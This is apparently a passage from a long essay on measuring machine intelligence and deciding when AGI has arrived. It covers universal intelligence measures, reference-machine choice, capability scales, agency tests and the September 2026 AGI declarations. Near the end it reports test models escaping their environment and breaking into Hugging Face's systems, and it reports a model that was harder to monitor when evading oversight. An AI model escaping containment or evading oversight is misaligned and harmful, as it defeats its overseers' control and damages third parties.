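An examiner could never test infinitely many environments, but she could test the simplest ones and ignore the rest, which have little weight. Calculating *K*, the length of the shortest program for an environment, is a bigger obstacle. To be certain that she had found the shortest program, she would have to know what every shorter program does. Some of those never finish, and Turing's result on the halting problem means that no procedure can always identify them. She could find successively shorter programs, but she would not generally know whether she had found the shortest.

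Legg and Hutter reply that they are offering a definition, not a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any pattern. Nobody can check for every pattern, so in practice they run many checks. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, took a similar approach to measuring intelligence. They generated random programs in a very simple programming language to serve as environments, then averaged the rewards that each of several learning programs earned across them.

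### How the choice of computer can reverse a ranking

Suppose there are only three environments, with *K* equal to 2, 3 and 5, so their weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. Agent A does very well in the first and badly in the others, while agent B does the opposite. A second reference machine might have different built-in instructions, so that the shortest programs for these environments are 4, 2 and 3 bits long.

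| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward, agent A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | |
| Expected reward, agent B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | |
| Weights, first machine | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/32 | A 0.256, B 0.241 |
| Weights, second machine | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1/8 | A 0.131, B 0.363 |

A is slightly more intelligent than B when measured with the first machine, but B is nearly three times as intelligent as A when measured with the second, even though neither agent has changed.

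A theorem limits the effect of switching machines. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other by running a translation program, so the switch changes *K* by no more than the length of that program. If *K* can change by up to *c* bits in either direction, each weight can change by a factor of up to 2^*c*, and A's lead is certain to survive only if its score is more than 2^(2*c*) times B's. In the example *c* is 2, so A would need more than 16 times B's score. A realistic translation program could easily be hundreds of bits long, which would make the guarantee useless.

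Legg and Hutter acknowledged that rankings could change, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple reference machines. Eight years later, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that the effect can be large. Leike and Hutter describe an environment in which one first action leads to "heaven", with the maximum reward for ever, and another leads to "hell", with no reward. They construct a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the weight. An agent then scores above 0.999 if its first action happens to lead to heaven, and below 0.001 if it leads to hell.

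The same trick works for any behaviour that a program can produce. On one reference machine, an agent that does nothing scores almost as high as any agent can, because most of the weight goes to an environment that punishes any action. Even the theoretically perfect agent, which Hutter calls AIXI, can score close to zero on a machine chosen to make it fail. Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is "entirely subjective".

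These machines are obviously contrived, and Leike and Hutter say that we should regard them as unnatural, but it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. The mathematician Markus Müller tried to derive the answer from how easily machines can imitate each other, but his calculation had no solution. Another idea is to allow only machines that need a short translation program to or from some standard machine, but then somebody must choose the standard. The result shows only that mathematics does not determine which machine to use, not that every reasonable choice gives a different ranking.

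Bennett thinks the problem is more fundamental than the choice of machine. Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as a property of software, but software affects the world only through hardware, and somebody in the world decides whether it has succeeded. The same program may therefore do well or badly depending on the hardware and the judge. He prefers to assess software, body and environment together, and calls one system more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can and some more. This avoids having to weight the tasks, but it leaves many pairs of systems unranked. For example, a dolphin and a person can each do things the other cannot, so neither would count as more adaptable.

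### A test for any subject at any speed

In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) set out to turn the definition into a practical test for people, animals, machines and extraterrestrials, whatever their intelligence or speed. They wanted it to be an *anytime* test, which an examiner could stop at any moment and still have an estimate, with accuracy improving the longer the test ran.

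They made several changes to Legg and Hutter's scheme. The environments must react quickly, since an examiner with an hour cannot use one that first responds after a million actions. The environments must also distinguish between agents, which rules out any that give the same reward whatever the agent does. They must be balanced, so that acting at random earns an average reward of zero. Complex environments count for more than they did under the original formula, where the simplest few can dominate. In the three-environment example, the first environment has over 60% of the total weight on the first machine.

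The test starts with simple environments, moves to more complex ones when the subject does well, and goes back to simpler ones when the subject does badly. It also gives slow subjects time to respond, without wasting the examiner's time on easy problems when a subject is fast.

Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, gave a non-adaptive version of the test to people and to Q-learning. Q-learning is a simple, widely used program that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings in each situation. Two objects moved around a small set of connected cells, one leaving rewards behind it and the other leaving penalties, so a good player would work out their route and follow the one leaving rewards. The people used a visual interface made for the test.

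People and Q-learning scored about the same. This was a serious problem for the test, because the people could hold conversations and learn new professions, while Q-learning could do neither. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues concluded that the results raised many questions, including whether examiners should choose environments by their simplicity.

The scores were probably similar because the exercises were short and the worlds were tiny, which left little for a more general intelligence to discover. A schoolchild and a mathematician would likewise score the same on a test of single-digit addition. A longer test with richer environments could check this explanation. It is also possible that the result was accurate and people are no better than Q-learning at learning from rewards in unfamiliar surroundings. Legg and Hutter's doubts about human scores allow for this.

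The researchers could see that something was wrong only because they already believed that people are more intelligent than Q-learning. They were using humans to check the test, even though the test did not measure its subjects against humans. If the same test ranked two machines that were both more capable than us, we would have no such belief to check the result against.

### Questions that a weaker examiner can set

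*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, October 2026) presents a test that replaces the abstract reference machine with a language model. The test shows the beginning of a sequence generated from a rule and asks for the next five terms. For example, taking the first letter of each chemical element's symbol gives H, H, L, B, B, C, N, O, F, N, N, followed by M, A, S, P, S.

Like the colour-blind man with the two balls, the examiner creates the answer herself, so she doesn't have to be able to solve the puzzle from the sequence alone. Software then puts each question through three checks:

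1. A language model follows the rule several times, to confirm that the rule always gives the same sequence.
2. Another search looks for a rival rule that is about as simple and fits the terms shown, but continues differently. If there is one, the software shows more terms or rejects the question.
3. A small language model, the reference model, tries to continue the sequence with the help of a hint, such as "chemical elements". If no hint works, the software discards the question.

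The third check also gives the question's difficulty, which is the number of bits needed to specify the hint plus the base-2 logarithm of the number of words or word fragments the model uses to work out the answer. The less likely the reference model is to produce the hint after seeing the sequence, the more bits are needed to specify it. If the model would produce a particular hint about once in a million attempts (about 20 bits) and then needs about 1,000 words or fragments to finish (about 10 bits), the difficulty is about 30 bits. Each further bit doubles the expected work of searching for the answer by trial and error. The figure is an upper limit, because there may be an easier hint that nobody has found.

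With Qwen3-14B, a model small enough to run on one modest graphics chip, 51 of 151 questions passed every check. Hernández-Orallo gave the questions to twelve models, including GPT-5.6 Sol but not GPT-6 Astra. Their success fell steadily as the difficulty rose, with a correlation of −0.79. A curve fitted to Sol's results falls below a one-third chance of success at 190 bits, while the hardest question was rated at 380 bits. A weak model therefore helped to set and grade questions that were too hard for a much stronger one, although only a few questions were in this range.

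Hernández-Orallo repeated the process with two other reference models, and his results contain a real case of the problem in the three-environment example. The last three columns give the difficulty, in bits, at which each model's fitted chance of success falls to one-third:

| Reference model | Questions passed | Hardest question | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
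| Qwen3-14B | 51 | 380 | 190 | 105 | 94 |
| Phi-4 | 38 | 187 | 178 | 97 | 125 |
| Qwen3-8B | 32 | 190 | 283 | 153 | 160 |

Haiku is ahead of Flash-Lite with the first reference model and behind it with the other two. Some of the difference may be due to chance, since there were few questions and each reference model passed a different set. With Qwen3-8B, Sol's figure of 283 bits is an extrapolation far beyond the hardest available question.

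Using a language model as the reference machine has a clear advantage over an arbitrary choice, because what is simple for the model is roughly what is simple for people who have read a lot. But it also makes the measure depend on humans again. Hernández-Orallo acknowledges that the questions are in English and dominated by Western culture. A machine that knew nothing about chemical symbols or months of the year would do badly however well it reasoned. The questions can be too hard for any person to answer, but each has a rule that someone can state in words.

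### Rating the demands of a task

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) also want scores that do not depend on how other people or machines perform. They rate each question on 18 scales, from 0 (no demand) to 5+. Eleven scales cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning or understanding other minds, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the question is and how long it takes.

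In one well-known puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Where will Sally look for it? This question might rate 4 for understanding other minds but 0 for working with quantities. A written guide describes every level of every scale, with examples. Five people used it to rate a sample of questions and discussed their differences until they agreed. GPT-4o rated the same questions, and its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with theirs. It then rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks.

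A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success on questions that make no higher demand on any other scale. Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of natural science. Its accuracy on the relevant questions was 62%, but would fall below 40% if the test were filled with copies of the hardest ones. Its ability would still be 4.3, because its success rate at each level would not change.

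The ratings can also predict whether a model will answer a particular question correctly. For example, a model with an ability of 2 in logic will probably fail a question that demands 4 in logic, however easy the question is in other ways. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program to make such predictions from the ratings and compared it with a language model trained on the text of the questions. They measured how often each predictor gave a higher chance of success to a question the tested model got right than to one it got wrong. Random guessing would do so 50% of the time.

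On questions from familiar tasks, both methods scored about 84%. On new kinds of task, the ratings scored 81% and the language model 79%. On entirely new benchmarks, the ratings fell to 75%, and the language model did much worse. The simple program took four seconds to train for each model it predicted, while the language model took 300 hours. AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI* reports that the work appeared in *Nature* in 2026.

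Choosing the scales requires human judgement. The *ADELE technical blog* explains that the team defined a moderate number of basic capabilities in advance instead of trying to discover them all from data. Zhou and colleagues adapted them largely from research on people and animals, and left out hearing because they were testing language models. No scale covers sensing magnetic fields, so a question that depended on it might receive low ratings even if nobody could answer it. One of the 18 scales uses people directly, rating length by the time a competent human would need.

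Zhou and colleagues suggest that future tests could include questions at level 7 or 8 on the scales, but someone would have to be able to tell such questions from those at level 6. Some of the 15 models already had ability scores above 5, but these scores depended on extending the models' curves beyond the rated questions. To fit the curves, the researchers assumed that success would fall to zero at level 20, and gave this assumption half the total weight. This is a reasonable way to constrain the curves, but it means that the highest ability scores partly reflect the assumption.

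### Measuring how well a system gets what it wants

An examiner might measure what a system brings about instead of setting it tasks. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, proposed a measure of *optimisation power*. The examiner ranks all the possible outcomes by how much the system prefers them, then works out what fraction rank at least as high as the one it achieved. The optimisation power, in bits, is the number of times the examiner would have to halve the full list to reach that fraction. A system that achieves the best of 1,024 outcomes has exerted 10 bits of optimisation power, and one that achieves the fourth best has exerted 8.

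The measure makes no reference to human performance, but the examiner needs to know the system's goal, because any result can get a high score if the goal is chosen afterwards. A Rubik's cube has about 4.3 × 10^19 possible arrangements, so someone who solves one scores about 65 bits. A child who twists the cube at random also scores 65 bits if the examiner then assumes she was aiming for the exact arrangement she ended up with.

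An examiner can infer a machine's goal from its behaviour on one occasion and test that inference on another. If the machine returns a cube to the same arrangement from several random starting points, chance is not a plausible explanation, even if the arrangement means nothing to us. But a marble also returns to the bottom of a bowl from wherever it is released, so the examiner would need some way to decide whether attributing a goal to the machine explains more than a simple physical rule does.

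In 2018 Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg proposed a formal way to make this decision. It builds on Dennett's idea that we treat something as having goals when this helps us predict it. They compare two kinds of explanation for a system's behaviour. In one, the system is a *device* that follows a fixed rule connecting inputs to outputs. In the other, it is an *agent* that chooses actions to serve a goal. Simpler explanations start with a higher probability, and the observed behaviour then raises or lowers the probability of each explanation.

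Suppose a robot makes 20 moves across a room. The hypothesis that it wants to reach its charger gives each move a probability of 90%, while the best fixed rule gives each 50%, so the moves favour the goal by 1.8^20, or about 127,000 to 1. If the goal takes 10 more bits to describe than the rule, the examiner divides by 2^10, or 1,024, which leaves odds of about 124 to 1 in favour of an agent. But if the goal takes 20 more bits in the language she uses for descriptions, the odds become about 8 to 1 against. More observations would eventually outweigh this difference, but when evidence is limited, the result depends on the choice of descriptive language, as Legg and Hutter's score does.

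In 2022 Zachary Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind proposed an intervention-based test for agents, which they define as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. Suppose somebody alters a heater so that it cools the room. A thermostat would keep switching the heater on when the room is cold, so the thermostat isn't an agent. A person who wanted to be warm would soon turn the heater off.

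The method can identify an agent without anyone knowing its goal in advance. Unlike observation alone, it distinguishes a system that happens to produce a result from one that acts in order to produce it. However, the examiner has to know which effects to alter and be able to alter them. She must also decide where the system begins and ends. Kenton and colleagues point out that the thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known about the altered heater, so the thermostat and the process that created it together form an agent, although the thermostat alone is not one.

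David Abel and colleagues argued in 2025 that this dependence on the observer is unavoidable. They consider four properties that people commonly require of an agent:

1. It has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings.
2. Its actions come from itself.
3. It has goals.
4. It adapts.

In their view, a system has each of these only relative to a frame of reference, which includes choices such as where to draw the system's boundary and which changes count as adaptation. An observer with a different frame could judge the same system differently.

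Some frames can still be better than others. Some predict behaviour with far less calculation, as in the case of Mrs Gardner's telephone call, which is a good reason to prefer them. People can also be right or wrong once they have agreed on a frame, just as they can about a train's speed once they agree to measure it relative to the track. But Abel and colleagues do rule out a detector that an examiner could point at an unfamiliar machine without making any choices first.

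These measures would settle only part of the question. A program that can only solve cubes exerts 65 bits of optimisation power each time and may pass a test for agency, but it isn't generally intelligent. The oracle in the *Nature* commentary, which only answers questions, might fail the agency test.

### What a person still has to choose

All of these measures depend on human choices, most obviously the choice of weights. An examiner cannot avoid weights by counting one system as more intelligent than another only if it does at least as well in every environment and better in some, because Leike and Hutter prove that this never happens across all computable environments. For any agent, some environment rewards exactly what that agent does and punishes everything else, so even an agent that does nothing beats the best learner in some environment. The comparison becomes useful only after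 someone decides which environments matter, which is close to Chilson and Schwitzgebel's reason for rejecting a single scale.

The test designer also chooses the rewards. In Legg and Hutter's formula, an agent that ignores its rewards scores badly. With a real subject, that low score may be a false negative, as it would have been for de Waal's chimpanzees, who could do the task but preferred to play.

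The interface may be the hardest part to choose well. In *On the universality of cognitive tests*, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013) cite Stephen Hawking, who could not speak and communicated slowly through assistants and equipment. A conventional intelligence test would have badly underrated him. His assistants knew that he had something to say and which movements to watch. In slides about their anytime test, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe note that evaluation becomes harder the less we know about the subject. To test the machine that steers microbes, someone would have to deliver even the rewards as chemical traces.

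An examiner can still find out how much a choice matters by varying it, but only if she knows she has made it. In Hernández-Orallo's trial, GPT-5.6 Sol reached the highest difficulty of the twelve models with all three reference models, while the order of Haiku and Flash-Lite depended on which reference model was used. An examiner can therefore be more confident that Sol is the strongest at these puzzles than about which of the other two is better.

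## Who decides that the line has been crossed, and when

Whichever measure an examiner uses, somebody has to decide which result counts as artificial general intelligence, and no public body has that job. Greg Brockman said that the US government had reviewed GPT-6 Astra and asked for no changes, but Constantin points out that the review is voluntary and is not an approval. The European Commission can evaluate a model only once it is on the market. The declarations of September 2026 therefore came from people who sell AI or the chips it runs on.

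### The September declarations

OpenAI released Astra on Thursday 3 September, at first to a limited set of organisations. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Brockman told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, and he closed the briefing with the words quoted in the headline. He also suggested that people would later date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model.

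Brockman was vaguer when reporters pressed him. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* quotes a report that, when asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, which took place before the launch, he said OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as the arrival of AGI, but that this had not happened. He thought the model that crosses most people's threshold might be Astra, the one before it or the one after. He was giving a personal opinion about a period of time, which is a much weaker claim than the headlines suggested.

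On Sunday 6 September, Jensen Huang wrote on X, "AGI has arrived." The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that he was replying to Chase Lochmiller, who had called Abilene, Texas, where his company built OpenAI's data centre, "the birthplace of AGI". Earlier the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published an essay calling for extreme caution. He argued that no laboratory could control and monitor its models well enough to keep enlarging them at full speed for much longer.

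ARC Prize, whose games had supplied the most striking result, called Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization" but declined to call it AGI. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that there was not yet enough evidence. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI systems' ability to improve themselves.

On 10 September the AGI Society compared Astra's results with the tests researchers have proposed. It found no generally accepted test for AGI, and several of the proposed ones had no result for Astra. One of these is the Lovelace Test, which a machine passes by producing something its designers cannot explain from the way they built it. The society could cite only earlier GPT models for that test and for Turing's game. Astra's published scores ranged from 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath to 41.4% on AutomationBench. The tests use different scales, so the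 spread alone does not show where Astra is weak.

The comparison also includes ten tasks that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage chose for a bet about what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. They range from following the plot of an unfamiliar film to writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. Marcus and Brundage agreed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality, and Marcus cited the tasks in his response to Huang. Judges may still disagree about whether a book is good enough for a Pulitzer, but neither man can easily change the list after seeing the results.

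Researchers outside the companies mostly remain doubtful. Toby Walsh, an AI professor, told Information Age that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test. Rebecca Johnson said in the same article that people excited about Astra had moved far too quickly from particular scores to claims about an era. In October, Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported concerns that Astra's record scores owed much to careful prompting.

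OpenAI has not published the evidence that its charter seems to require. The charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, and the company has a test of such work, GDPval. But as EconoTimes (2026) pointed out in October, OpenAI gave no GDPval score for Astra.

### Why nobody can name the day

Brockman's uncertainty about which model deserves the name is reasonable if machines have become more general by small steps. The ancient paradox of the heap explains why:

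1. A million grains of sand make a heap.
2. Taking one grain from a heap always leaves a heap.
3. So a single grain, which is what remains after 999,999 removals, is a heap.

If removing one grain from a heap of sand always leaves a heap, then a single grain is a heap. That conclusion is absurd, yet nobody can point to the grain whose removal made the difference. Now suppose that a company's models master one more task each day from a list of 10,000. They are plainly narrow on the first day and plainly general by the last, but it is hard to believe that learning to fill in one more kind of tax form made them general.

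Philosophers disagree about how to solve the paradox. Timothy Williamson thinks there is an exact number of grains at which a heap begins, but that we cannot know it. Kit Fine thinks there are many acceptable ways to make the word "heap" precise, and that a statement is true only if it is true on all of them. On his view, it is true that AGI has a first day, because every precise definition gives it one, but there may be no particular day that we can truly call the first, because the definitions may give different days. An examiner could not use either view to find the date.

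People who believe that AGI already exists also have trouble saying when it arrived. The novelist Robin Sloan writes in *Winter Garden* that AGI is here and "When exactly it arrived, we'll never know". *AGI is Here*, an online essay, declares that a "minimum viable AGI" has arrived, then raises the question of whether it should have been declared several models earlier.

A vague boundary matters less when the change is sudden. If a lorry tips out a tonne of sand, everyone can agree when the heap appeared. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose almost that abruptly, but one set of games covers only a small part of what AGI requires. People can also settle a date by convention, as the law does by making everyone an adult on their eighteenth birthday. But somebody needs the authority to set a convention, and nobody has that authority for AGI.

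Geoffrey Irving, one of the computer scientists behind the debate protocols, compares approaching AGI to driving to the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco, which has no agreed boundary. Everyone in the car agrees that they have not arrived while they are far away, but they start to argue as they get close.

Suppose ten passengers each have a different idea of where the Bay Area starts. When one thinks they have arrived, nine of the 45 possible pairs of passengers disagree, and when five think so, 25 pairs do. Disagreement then falls, and it disappears once all ten think they have arrived. So if machines are approaching AGI, we should expect growing disagreement about whether they have reached it. That growth is weak evidence that they are approaching it, because disagreement would also grow if more people joined the debate or if some of them began to profit from saying that AGI has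 arrived.

### Changing the standard

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. After IBM's Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996, Hofstadter told the *New York Times* that he had once believed chess required thought and now realised that it did not. The historian Pamela McCorduck had already noticed that critics respond to each new thing a computer can do by saying that it isn't thinking.

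Lowering one's opinion of a test after a machine passes it is sometimes fair. Hofstadter had believed that only a general intelligence could play such good chess, so a win would have been overwhelming evidence of one. Deep Blue played that well but could do nothing else, which showed that winning was much weaker evidence than he had thought. A change of standard is more suspicious when the critic offers no replacement, because then no result could ever count in the machine's favour. ARC Prize avoided most of this criticism by stating the limits of its games before anyone had solved them.

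Standards have also become easier to meet. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted in 1970 that machines would soon read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. The later "coffee test" requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee, but many current definitions have no physical requirements.

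The consultancy Forrester had forecast that the first stage of AGI would come between 2026 and 2030, and its *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* says that this stage has begun. But it describes a system at this stage as working within a specific domain under close supervision. By most researchers' definitions, such a system would not be general.

There is plenty of evidence of commercial motives in September. The Next Web reports that Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February and held $99 billion of shares in its customers. In his post, Huang mentioned that OpenAI had used more than 100,000 Nvidia chips to train Astra, and promised that 400,000 more would follow. Lochmiller's company was raising about $3 billion at the time. As The Next Web says, none of this makes the claim false.

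Huang's record is a better reason to discount his announcement. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he said in March that "AGI has already been achieved", although recent research papers said that it had not. The best models at that time could hardly play the ARC Prize games that Astra later mastered, yet Huang's two announcements were much the same. If someone would say that AGI is here whether or not Astra can learn unfamiliar games, their statement gives us almost no information about Astra. The same applies to a critic who would deny that AGI is here whatever Astra did.

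Declaring that AGI has arrived is not always in a company's interest. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI "not a super-useful term" (Fortune, 2025). His company was then renegotiating an agreement with Microsoft in which the term had financial consequences. Investors seemed unimpressed by Huang's announcement, and Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, tried to explain why.

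### The panel that would have decided

For six months there was a formal procedure for deciding whether one company, OpenAI, had built AGI. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, and their agreements made some of Microsoft's rights depend on whether OpenAI's own board decided that AGI had been achieved. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that the two companies had also agreed on a financial definition, under which AGI meant systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits.

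On 28 October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The Chinese news site Huxiu describes the terms in *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* ("In fact, AGI will not arrive in the way we imagine", 2026). OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel confirmed AGI. Microsoft would keep its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel confirmed AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft's licence to use OpenAI's models and products would last until 2032 in either case, and would cover models made after AGI.

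OpenAI therefore stood to gain from an early verdict and Microsoft from a late one, which is a good reason to let someone else decide. But the announcement did not say who would choose the experts or what evidence they would need. Because no exact boundary exists, a panel could only have set one by decision, as a jury does when it has to say whether a driver was careless.

In a joint statement in February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said that the definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved had not changed. On 27 April they announced an agreement under which their commercial terms no longer depend on that determination. OpenAI's revenue payments continue until 2030, regardless of its technological progress. Microsoft's licence still runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive.

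By September, Brockman could say that AGI was here without starting a dispute about money. Under the October terms, a formal declaration by OpenAI would have gone to the panel, whose members had no stake in the answer and might have had to reach a judgement, or even publish one. The companies evidently found it easier to agree on two dates than to rely on anyone to recognise AGI.

### No alarm and no milestone

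In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that no event would ever make it generally acceptable to say that AGI was near. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those who were with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky attributed the difference to people looking to each other before reacting, and argued that a fire alarm works largely because it assures everyone that they can leave without looking foolish.

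He thought AGI would have no equivalent, partly because even inventors can misjudge how close they are. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for another fifty years, but the brothers flew in 1903. Experts who find their tools frustrating may likewise feel that AGI is far away until shortly before somebody builds it.

The events of 2026 suggest that Yudkowsky was too pessimistic about what people would dare to say without a shared signal. It is now acceptable, at least in the industry, to say that AGI is near or already here, and in July Pachocki signed an open letter asking the US government to pace the development of AI. But Yudkowsky was largely right that there would be no shared signal. The change came gradually, and no single event caused it. Such a signal should also make people act together, but many listeners took the September declarations for advertising,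 and Siegler concluded that AGI had become a marketing term.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in *AGI Is Not a Milestone* (2025) that no level of ability leads to sudden effects on society, so there is nothing for such a signal to mark. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose first use made it obvious that something had changed. Most useful technologies affect an economy slowly, as people find uses for them and reorganise their work. A company's announcement that it has AGI therefore doesn't help a business or a government decide what to do next.

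In November 2026 the two wrote *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* with Rishi Bommasani. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but think that changes in people and organisations will determine how quickly it has effects. They also see a growing gap between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. If that gap persists, a model could pass every test that people know how to grade, and people could still be unsure how general it is.

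Yudkowsky, Kapoor and Narayanan could all accept that AGI will have no recognisable first day. They disagree about whether that is dangerous, which depends on whether an ability can do great harm or good before institutions have time to adapt. The quiet days after Astra's release fit Kapoor and Narayanan's view. An earlier incident fits it less well. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their closed environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This happened without anyone having to adopt the models or reorganise a business.

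AI research is another possible exception. If models greatly sped up the development of better models, the effect could begin inside one company. Kapoor, Narayanan and Bommasani take this possibility seriously but do not assume it would lead to superintelligence. Neither exception depends on deciding whether a system is AGI, since breaking into computers and doing AI research are specific abilities.

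Huxiu gives a different reason to doubt that AGI is the line to watch. Companies that redesign their work around AI may cut junior jobs, lose old skills and drop their manual procedures, until they can no longer operate without it. This dependence could develop with models that no panel would call AGI, and nobody would announce it.

### Thresholds for particular abilities

OpenAI already makes some decisions without asking whether a model is generally intelligent. Under its safety rules, a model reaches the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity if it could find and exploit unknown weaknesses across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated critical. According to Axios, the company slowed the release to add safety tests once it thought Astra might reach the threshold, and limited the most powerful cyber abilities to a small group of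 trusted testers.

OpenAI acted on the finding about one ability, but apparently not on its president's opinion about AGI. A threshold for a single ability is also easier to check than one for AGI. Its wording is still vague, because some networks are better protected than others, but an examiner can build a network, let the model attack it and see whether it gets in. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra this way.

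Such thresholds can largely replace a verdict on AGI in decisions about releasing or restricting a model. They are less able to guarantee that nothing important has been missed. OpenAI wrote its own threshold and judged its own model against it, so its commercial interests could affect both. It also acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models in tests of whether it could evade oversight.

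Test results can depend on the harness here too. Huxiu reports that in August OpenAI found it had run safety tests on its GPT-Live system with a different configuration from the one it released. When it repeated the tests, some results changed significantly. A model could therefore stay below a threshold during testing and exceed it after a company connects the model to better software.

Each threshold also covers only an ability that somebody thought to include. An examiner could test a model's skill in hacking, biology and AI research and find nothing alarming, even though moderate skill in all three might matter more than any one of them alone. The machine that steers ocean microbes would cross none of the thresholds, because nobody would have written one for that ability.
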